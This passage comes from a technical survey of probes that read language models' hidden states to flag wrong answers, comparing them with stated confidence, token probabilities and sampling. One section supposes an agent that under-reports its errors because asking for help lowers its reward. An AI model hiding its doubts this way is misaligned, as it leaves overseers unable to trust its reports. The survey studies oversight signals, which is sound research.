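L = (1 − ω) Σ<sub>tokens</sub> w·ℓ(y, p) + ω Σ<sub>entities</sub> ℓ(y, max p)

Here p is the estimated probability that a token belongs to an error. The label y is 1 if the token does belong to an error and 0 otherwise, and the loss ℓ is −ln p when y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from the token part to the entity part.

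Suppose the three tokens of a wrong date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token part of the loss is 4.0 before weighting, because two of the tokens score low. The entity part is 0.1, because it uses only the highest token score. If the date were correct, the same scores would give an entity part of 2.3, because every token in a correct entity should score low. The highest token score is also used as the entity's score in testing.

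The researchers compared a linear probe with one that uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers. They trained these matrices together with the probe. This training changes the hidden states, as the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues did, so the LoRA probe's results don't show what the original states contained.

LoRA can also change the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA without any restraint raised the AUROC on long answers from 0.854 to 0.894 but lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a penalty on changes to the model's token probabilities, the AUROC was 0.890 and MMLU accuracy was 71.2%.

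The next table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers did not use in training. The output-side column gives the best of three signals: semantic entropy and two signals based on token probabilities. Recall is measured at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Test set | Output-side AUROC | Linear AUROC | LoRA AUROC | Linear recall | LoRA recall |
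|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

The trivia results probably overstate how well these methods detect errors. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed the questions that the model sometimes gets right, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. Even so, the linear probe scored lower than the entropy of the token probabilities for the 8B model (0.918 versus 0.938).

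Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, but they make poorer training data. A probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than a probe trained on long answers, even though it had more training examples. A probe trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. A developer who wants to monitor long reports therefore can't rely on a trivia set alone for training.

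A probe can use one model's hidden states to detect errors in an answer written by another. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models and ran each on text written by the others. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text, and probes on larger models did better. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar result for probes that read only the question. A company could therefore monitor a closed model by passing its answers through an open one, though it would have to run that second model.

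### What a reader of one long answer would see

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use, despite AUROCs around 0.9. For example, if an answer contains 50 entities and ten are wrong, a probe with a recall of about 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags seven of the ten errors and four of the 40 correct entities. The reader can't distinguish the three missed errors from the correct entities that weren't flagged.

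If only two of the 50 entities are wrong, the probe will flag one or two errors and about five correct entities, so most of the flags will be false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem if the system must make one decision about the whole answer. Suppose it escalates whenever the probe flags at least one entity, and that false alarms are independent. With a 10% false alarm rate per entity, an answer with 50 correct entities has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of avoiding escalation. The system would escalate nearly every long answer, whether it contained errors or not. To escalate only 10% of fully correct answers of this length, the system would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per entity. Obeso and colleagues don't report recall at that rate, but it would be lower than 70%. These numbers are rough because false alarms in a real answer are probably not independent.

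A more promising use is to check only what the probe flags. In the first example, a search tool or a human would look up 11 entities instead of 50 and find seven of the ten errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the three missed errors would do.

Obeso and colleagues tested a system on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that replaced an answer with "I don't know" if the probe scored any token above 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of questions answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%. If the system had escalated these cases instead of abstaining, about four in five would have been real errors. That is a good rate for a reviewer, but it depends on using questions that the model mostly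 gets wrong.

The method also uses a narrow definition of error. If an answer falsely says that a real senator opposed a real treaty, no single entity is invented. The labelling sometimes handled such cases by marking a whole phrase. The training did not target reasoning errors or contradictions with a document in the prompt, and an agent that works from files and tool results can easily make both.

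Surprisingly, probes trained on factual answers separated right solutions from wrong ones on MATH, with an AUROC of 0.864 or more for the 70B model. The researchers gave each solution the highest score that the probe assigned to any of its tokens. The probes may have learned something broader than factual error.

### Three ways for reasoning to fail

When a model's chain of reasoning is wrong, a second attempt may succeed, or the problem may be beyond the model, so that only a stronger model or a human can help. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests whether a probe can distinguish these cases. The experiments use 35,854 hard mathematics problems and two versions of the reasoning model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled about four attempts per problem, or 144,000 for each model.

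They divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong attempt, they went back to the start and to about every second step, had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They call an attempt recoverable at a given step if the success rate is above 10% there or at any later step. This gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the attempt is unrecoverable from the start.
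- In a near miss, it stays recoverable to the end, although the final answer is wrong.
- In what the paper calls a PIT, it is recoverable at first and becomes unrecoverable partway through.

For example, if the success rates at five successive points are 0.50, 0.25, 0.50, 0 and 0, the attempt is a PIT that becomes unrecoverable at the fourth point. The drop at the second point doesn't count, because the rate recovers afterwards.

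The main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at one token per step. In training, every step of an attempt gets the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. On new problems, the probe separated right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger.

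The researchers compared the probe with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text and no hidden states. The features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead of about 0.035 is statistically significant, but it is below the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for counting it as a use of hidden-state information. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe does not merely duplicate the text classifier.

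The next table shows the share of each type of failure that the probe missed when the threshold was an estimated 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

For the 8B model, the probe caught only about 22% of all errors at this threshold, but it could still be well calibrated. About 83% of the attempts were correct, so a calibrated probe would seldom put the chance of a correct answer below 50%. If it gives 100 attempts an 80% chance of being correct, about 20 of them will be wrong, and all 20 count as missed.

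The difference between the types is a separate problem, because it affects which errors the probe flags first. The probe is best at catching near misses, which the model could often fix with another attempt, but these made up fewer than one in ten of the 8B model's errors. More than half were capability gaps, problems that the model can't solve at all, and the probe misses most of them. A system that escalates to a stronger model most needs to catch those problems. The researchers did not measure the same miss rates for the text classifier, which may have the same weakness.

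Differences in length or difficulty between PITs and near misses could be part of the explanation. After the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate at the start, the 8B probe still missed PITs more often, by 12.5 percentage points. For the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set as the smallest effect of interest.

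Another possible explanation is the training labels. If they mark every failure only as "wrong", the probe isn't trained to distinguish one kind of failure from another. It learns to lower its estimate when an attempt looks unlike the correct ones. A near miss may look uncertain to the end, because some continuations still reach the right answer. In a PIT, almost all the late continuations fail, and the model may be as settled on its mistake as it would be on a correct result, so its hidden states may resemble those of a correct attempt. This explanation fits the miss rates, but nobody has tested it.

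The researchers also showed that a probe of the hidden states can tend to rank near misses above PITs. They trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but for wrong attempts they replaced the final label with the measured success rates. For the 8B model, the original probe gave a random PIT a higher chance of being right than a random near miss 76% of the time, while the new probe did so 40% of the time. The new probe's overall AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 0.025 lower. The two probes also differ in how they weight the steps, which steps they can combine, and how long they trained, so the labels may not fully explain the change. Training the original design on the new labels would settle this, but that experiment has not been done.

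Neither probe directly separates capability gaps from PITs, a distinction that matters when deciding whether to retry or escalate. The researchers built another classifier for this, using a much larger set of features that an auxiliary network derives from the hidden states. For the 8B model, it reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best method without hidden states and 0.646 for the same classifier on the hidden states themselves. It works only after something else has established that the answer is wrong.

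### Finding the step that went wrong

A reviewer who receives a long chain of reasoning would save time if the alarm also showed where the problem began. The researchers trained a probe on the 4B model to find the step at which a PIT becomes unrecoverable. They compared it with a rule that always picks a step at the same fraction of the way through, regardless of content. This rule is a strong baseline because these steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

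The probe picked a step within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of cases, and the rule did so in 46.9%. In ten training runs, the probe never beat the rule. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one version of the training loss but showed no clear lead with the other. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates success rates, and it scored 43% against the rule's 50%. With current methods, then, a reviewer can use the alarm to choose which attempt to check, but not which step.

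Two flaws in the data make this result less conclusive. The labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, so the "right" step is uncertain. The probes also read tokens earlier than intended, because of an error in how the researchers stored positions. For about half of the attempts, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The choice of token mattered a lot for Orgad and colleagues, so reading the wrong tokens may have lowered the results for detection as well as for location.

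Instead of using a probe, a system can sample continuations during use. A search that tries selected points and narrows the range came within two steps of the right one in 80.4% of cases, after checking 6.6 points on average. The 80.4% figure is too favourable because the search used the same samples that define the right step. Checking each point also requires several extra runs of the model.

### Two attempts at the same question

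A probe applied to an answer may still rely mostly on the question, and a good AUROC over many questions can't rule this out. A stricter test takes a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the probe gives the right one a higher probability of being correct.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times, so a probe can read the same layer at four stages of the computation.

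In the paper's first test, a probe read the model's hidden states on logic problems, up to the line that gives the final answer. The hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.652, for text length and token probabilities, to 0.763. But in an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe read. The result therefore combines predicting success with checking an answer already written. Either would be useful for escalation, but the result can't show that the probe detects trouble before the model commits to an answer.

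The paper's test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning avoids this problem by leaving out cases that already state an answer. On a set of harder logic problems, the probe ranked the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, where chance is 50%. Both attempts in a pair answer the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result. Timing may explain much of it, because the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner in most pairs. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt finished first and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may have detected early signs that the model would answer quickly.

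The evidence is weaker outside this setting. On school-level math problems from GSM8K, the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 53% of 253 pairs. On the logic task with a related model, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Neither result is clearly different from chance. In the GSM8K test, about 95% of the model's answers were correct, which left few wrong ones to compare.

A separate task in the paper tested how the signal develops within a single token's computation by having a probe pick the best of several finished answers. The probe, reading layer 8, chose correctly 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. Some of the wrong answers were deliberately altered versions of correct ones, so the probe may have partly detected the alterations. Probes trained on scrambled labels also scored between 33% and 42%, which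 remains unexplained. Accuracy clearly rises across the loops, but after the first loop it is hardly better than that of the scrambled-label probes.

Even the within-question result doesn't show that hidden states are needed. A simple classifier that counts the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked the correct attempt higher in 75% of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe did.

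## Do probes catch errors that the model does not report?

A probe's value as an alarm depends on how many errors it flags that the agent does not report. A probe can detect most of an agent's errors and still add little if the agent reports the same errors itself.

### Counting the errors that only the probe flags

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. It reports 40 of them, by expressing doubt or asking for help, and the probe flags 70. The number of errors that only the probe flags depends on how many of the 40 reported errors it also flags.

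| | Greatest overlap | No relation | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports and probe flags | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Only the agent reports | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Only the probe flags | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Neither | 30 | 18 | 0 |

The probe's recall is 70% in every column, but the number of errors it catches that the agent does not report ranges from 30 to 60. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range. Hard tasks tend to make the agent report doubt and the probe flag the task, so the errors they catch should overlap more than if the two were independent.

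At a false alarm rate of 10%, the probe also flags 90 of the 900 correct tasks. In the middle column, a reviewer would check 132 tasks that the agent had not reported and find 42 errors. If the agent raised no doubts about correct tasks, a reviewer who picked 132 unreported tasks at random would find about eight errors.

Two signals with the same AUROC may give high alarm scores to the same errors or to different ones. Most of the comparisons below score each signal separately, so they don't measure this overlap.

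The number of errors that an agent reports also depends on how the developer asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. When the models were allowed to pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass, they passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had claimed at least 90% confidence. A probe can therefore seem to catch many unreported errors only because the developer asked the agent in an uninformative way.

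### Better calibration without better ranking

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a correctness probe with stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts. The forecasts came from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. The model gives a probability with each forecast and is overconfident when that probability is high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44%.

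The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did. A developer might get much of the improvement in calibration by rescaling the stated confidence, as Kaddour and colleagues did for software tasks.

The probe could still be useful if it gives high alarm scores to errors that the model does not report. To find out, a developer would combine the probe's score with the model's own and check whether the AUROC rises.

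On two larger general-purpose models from the GLM family, the probe also ranked forecasts better. Sarfati and colleagues tested each on 2,960 forecasts.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated-confidence AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated-confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

In some of these cases, the model had already written its answer or a probability in the reasoning that the probe read. Without these cases, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash the difference was 0.055, and the interval included zero, partly because only 423 forecasts remained. The results for one of the three forecasting models are therefore good evidence that a probe ranks errors better than stated confidence does.

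The probe did better on mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues sampled 580 solutions to 145 competition problems and compared the probe with token probabilities and with rescaled stated confidence. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, while the best output-side signal, token probability, had 0.752. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. The smaller gap suggests that such training can make the output reflect more of the information the probe uses, although the researchers also prompted the two versions differently.

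In a separate experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt and looked for changes in the forecast. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated samples. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases, and for this reason they describe the probe as a lie detector. But comparing the two stated probabilities would also show that the article had mattered, without reading any hidden states.

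### Detecting a planted error is not predicting a wrong answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal an error when its output doesn't mention one. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 further versions in which one earlier step had a wrong answer, presented as the model's own. The wrong answers included some that were off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They ran four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

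Without extended reasoning, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 analysed solutions. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave very high or very low values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

Goel and colleagues used a linear probe to separate contexts with a planted error from clean ones, and its AUROC was above 0.98 in every setting. The best signal from token probabilities reached 0.694. But the same probe did no better than guessing at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

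The researchers trained this probe to recognise planted errors, not wrong answers, so its failure doesn't show that a correctness probe would also fail. It does show that a probe can detect one property of the model's state almost perfectly without predicting what the model will do. Planted errors are convenient for testing an alarm because they are already labelled, but a high AUROC on them may be weak evidence of high recall on the agent's own failures.

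Part of the 0.98 may come from the text alone. On one model, a probe reached about 0.91 using only the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer. Since those vectors contain no context, the probe must have used differences in the words and digits themselves.

The paper also defines failure narrowly, counting a case only if the model answered correctly without the planted error and incorrectly with it. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of problems with no planted error, so most of their wrong answers would have been wrong anyway and don't count as failures. The near-chance result therefore concerns whether the planted error made the answer wrong, not whether the answer was wrong.

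Acting on the probe's alarm did not help much. In 65 cases with a planted error, Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B redo the previous step whenever the probe raised the alarm. This corrected 21 wrong final answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Telling the model to recheck its work had no effect on whether any final answer was right. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest alarm score corrected four answers and made one wrong.

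### Other output-side signals beat stated confidence too

A probe can predict errors better than stated confidence does by using information that is also available elsewhere in the output. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with "internal confidence", the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This measure comes from the model's output, so the study is not evidence for probes. Two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, named the dish in 100 photographs. Each photograph had a clean version and 18 degraded ones, which gave 3,800 predictions. The table shows three of the conditions for Qwen2-VL-2B.

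| Photographs | Accuracy | Stated-confidence AUROC | Token-probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The large difference on clean photographs depends on where a single error falls in the ranking, because accuracy there was 99%. Strong glare is a better test because it produced about 13 errors, and token probability had a clear lead there. It lost that lead in very dark photographs, where the model made most of its errors. The model's stated confidence stayed near 90% in all conditions. The results support using token probabilities instead, but only when the photographs are reasonably clear.

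Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the same 842 questions: stated confidence, a linear probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + b(1 − b)

where b is the share of questions the model answers correctly, here 28%. To compute the other two terms, they group the questions by predicted probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the prediction and the observed success rate in each group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and b, so higher is better. A model that stated 28% for every question would have perfect reliability and no resolution, and nobody could use its confidence to decide what to escalate.

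| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score, because after calibration it mostly stays close to the average success rate. The probe is clearly more informative, but agreement between ten samples of the output is slightly better than the probe. A developer who compared the probe only with stated confidence would wrongly conclude that hidden states were needed.

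Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as producing one, so the probe could still be the better choice. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer would be right, and they used only hidden states from the prompt. A probe trained to predict correctness from the answer's hidden states might do better.

### What hidden states add to everything else

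A developer who already has the text, token probabilities and repeated samples needs to know how much a probe improves on all of them together. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They built one error detector from all the output-side information they had, added a probe's score, and computed the difference:

gain = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

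where S* is the output-side detector and H is the probe's score.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique or weakness counts as correct. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice questions. The output-side information is divided into five blocks.

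| Block | Open-ended task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The identifiers given | The letter chosen |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The whole response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Scores of the four letters, agreement between samples |
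| Prompt | The prompt and type of task | The question and all options |

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each block to produce one error score. A second logistic regression combines the five scores into S*. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden states about 70% of the way through the model's layers and added its score to the second regression as a sixth input. Everything else stayed the same, and no prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

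The last column of the next table divides the gain by the distance between the output-side AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

| Model and task | Output-side AUROC | Probe AUROC | Combined AUROC | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
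| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are much smaller than you would expect from the probe's own AUROC. Qwen's probe reached an AUROC of 0.944 on the open-ended task, yet adding it improved the detector's AUROC by only 0.0016. On multiple choice, a gain of 0.029 means that the detector correctly orders about three more of every 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

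The gains on the open-ended task are so small partly because the output-side AUROC is already 0.989, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. The gains on the two tasks are much closer when measured as a share of the possible improvement. The open-ended result therefore doesn't show that hidden states contain less extra information on that task.

The ceiling comes from how Li and colleagues defined an error. They counted an answer as wrong when its identifier didn't exist, so the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Identifiers also recurred across the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which ones were invented. In a further analysis, they split the identifiers into five groups and tested on a group left out of training. For Qwen, the output-side AUROC fell to 0.809 and the gain from adding the probe rose to 0.029, again about 15% of the remaining distance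 to a perfect 1. The comparison is rough, because this analysis uses somewhat different labels and hidden states, and its combined output-side detector may be slightly worse than its best single block. It suggests that the main open-ended result understates what a probe would add when an agent meets unfamiliar cases.

The gain also depends on how much of the output the developer uses. Llama tended to explain its multiple-choice answers, but the text block contained only the option it chose. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The gain hardly changed for Qwen, which usually answered with just a letter.

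Removing the generation and sampling block had a much larger effect. For Qwen on multiple choice, the output-side AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding the probe rose from 0.029 to 0.257, although the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. The same probe added more because it now supplied information that token probabilities and agreement between samples had provided before. A comparison with stated confidence alone has the same weakness, because the probe's measured gain includes any information it supplies beyond stated confidence, even if a developer could get that information from the rest of the output.

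Even with these output-side signals, the baseline could be stronger. The text blocks use word and character frequencies, and a language model trained to judge the response might find more. The multiple-choice baseline also left out stated confidence. But the probe read one fixed layer, and another layer might have added more. Li and colleagues tried several other types of probe on Qwen's multiple-choice answers, and none beat the gain of 0.029. They did not measure recall at a fixed false alarm rate, so their results don't provide the numbers needed for the table of 100 errors.

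### An agent with a reason to stay silent

A probe should add more to stated confidence when the agent has a reason to under-report its errors. Suppose the agent in the first example learns that asking for help lowers its reward, and reports 10 of its 100 errors instead of 40. If the probe still flags 70 of the errors, it catches between 60 and 70 that the agent does not report.

Pressure on an agent to look confident might not change a probe's gain over all output-side signals. An agent that stops expressing doubt may still give its answers low token probabilities, and its repeated samples may still disagree. The probe's gain would grow only if the pressure affected these signals too and left the hidden states readable.

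Whether a probe catches an unreported error also depends on why the agent didn't report it. Rewarding the agent for silence would produce more errors that it suspects but doesn't mention, and a probe that partly detects the model's judgement of its own work could catch those.

None of the six studies compared here tested this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* points out that reasoning models often learn from rewards given only for right answers, so admitting uncertainty earns no reward, but it doesn't vary that incentive. Ghosh and colleagues used an explicit penalty for wrong answers, but this gave the model a reason to pass, not to hide its doubts. A suitable experiment would run the same agent with and without a penalty for asking for help, and compute Li and colleagues' gain in both conditions.

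### Training the model to state the probe's score

A developer can use a probe once to teach the model to state its confidence more accurately, instead of running the probe beside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* does this with Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model Ministral 3. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each trivia question, and a probe scored each response from the hidden state just before the final answer. They then replaced the confidence stated in the response with the probe's score. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The edited response keeps the wrong answer but lowers the confidence to 66.

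The number had to change everywhere it appeared in the reasoning, and another language model checked that the wording still fitted the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model, which had no instruction or reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses. The fine-tuned model states its confidence in text, so a system can use that confidence without access to hidden states.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three sets of factual questions that the training didn't include.

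| Source of the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Same fine-tuning, confidence left unchanged | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on the success rate over repeated samples | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The second row shows that the improvement comes from the new confidence numbers, not from fine-tuning itself. The rise in AUROC also means the training did more than rescale the old confidence. Giving every response to a question the average probe score for that question lowered the ECE further, to 0.099.

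The probe's score works better than the success rate, even though the success rate is a more accurate estimate of how often the model answers each training question correctly. The researchers suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the model's hidden states, so the model can reproduce it on new questions. The success rate also reflects differences between questions that the hidden states don't encode, which the model can only memorise.

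ConfTuner, an earlier method, improves stated confidence without a probe. It trains the final confidence number directly on whether the answer was right, and it achieved the highest AUROC. But it doesn't train any confidence stated in the reasoning. When a response gave a number in both places, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases for ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's score. That mismatch could mislead a reviewer who reads the reasoning.

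On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, this training nearly closed the gap between the model's stated confidence and the probe. The original Qwen model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.729, and the probe had 0.857. After training on the probe's score, stated confidence reached 0.854. Running the original probe as well would barely improve the ranking on these questions, unless it caught different errors. But the signal again depends on what the model says, so later training that rewards confident language could distort it.

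The researchers also looked at MMLU questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe's average estimate of the probability that these answers were right was still 0.67, and the other confidence measures were also high. Many of these errors would fall in the "neither" row of the table of 100 errors, and a model trained on the probe's score would not report them either.

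## What does a correctness probe measure, and does it work on new tasks?

The hardest errors to escalate are those the model assesses as correct, because the agent doesn't flag them and will confirm its work if asked. A probe can catch such an error only if the hidden states contain information about correctness that differs from the model's own assessment. Even then, training doesn't guarantee that the probe will find that information. The training labels record whether each answer was right, but the model's assessment usually matches them, so a probe can fit the labels by learning either correctness or the model's assessment.

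### Right, or believed to be right?

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated objective correctness from the model's self-judgement by studying cases where they disagree. Each answer is labelled for objective correctness using an answer key, and for self-judgement by asking the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The two labels divide the answers into four cells.

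| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The hidden state comes from the last token of the answer, before the follow-up question. If μ_A is the average hidden state in cell A, and so on, then Lu defines three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

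W_meta is the average difference between answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, when both are right or both are wrong. W_truth is the average difference between right and wrong answers that the model judged the same way. Their sum is W_mix, which contrasts right answers that the model endorses with wrong answers that it rejects. If most of an ordinary probe's training data falls in cells A and D, the probe will resemble W_mix.

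Suppose that each hidden state consisted of two numbers, the first related to correctness and the second, more strongly, to self-judgement. Let the cell averages be A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). Then W_truth = (2, 0), W_meta = (0, 4) and W_mix = (2, 4). The dot product of W_mix with each average is 10 for A, 6 for C, −6 for B and −10 for D, so the W_mix probe ranks wrong answers that the model believes (C) above right answers that it doubts (B).

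A high AUROC can hide this. Suppose A and D contain 45 answers each, B and C contain five each, and every answer has its cell's average score. The probe then correctly orders 2,475 of the 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, for an AUROC of 0.99. With a threshold at zero, the probe flags all 45 wrong answers that the model would label wrong if asked, and none of the five that the model would label right.

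Lu tested real models on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that the model got right at least once and wrong at least once, and randomly picked one right and one wrong answer to each. Lu then kept a pair only if the model was at least 70% confident in its judgment of each answer, whether it judged the answer right or wrong.

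The conflict test uses only cells B and C. A direction that follows correctness should score B above C, and one that follows self-judgement should do the reverse.

Even a probe trained without self-judgement labels followed the model's self-judgement. It was a difference-of-means probe like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but applied to answers instead of questions. Lu trained it in one domain and tested it in the other, in both directions, for four models. In all eight cases, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874 for this ranking.

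The next table gives AUROCs for the two separate directions, averaged over layers from 40% to 80% of the way through each model. The W_meta column is for ranking endorsed answers above rejected ones, and the W_truth column is for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | W_meta | W_truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Math | 0.670 | 0.368 |
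| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films | Math | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Math | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Math | 0.776 | 0.441 |

W_meta transfers in every row. W_truth, which should isolate correctness, has an AUROC below 0.5 in every row. Flipping its sign wouldn't fix this, because on conflict cases reversing a ranking by correctness gives a ranking by self-judgement. W_truth does little better within a single domain, where only Llama on math has an AUROC above 0.5.

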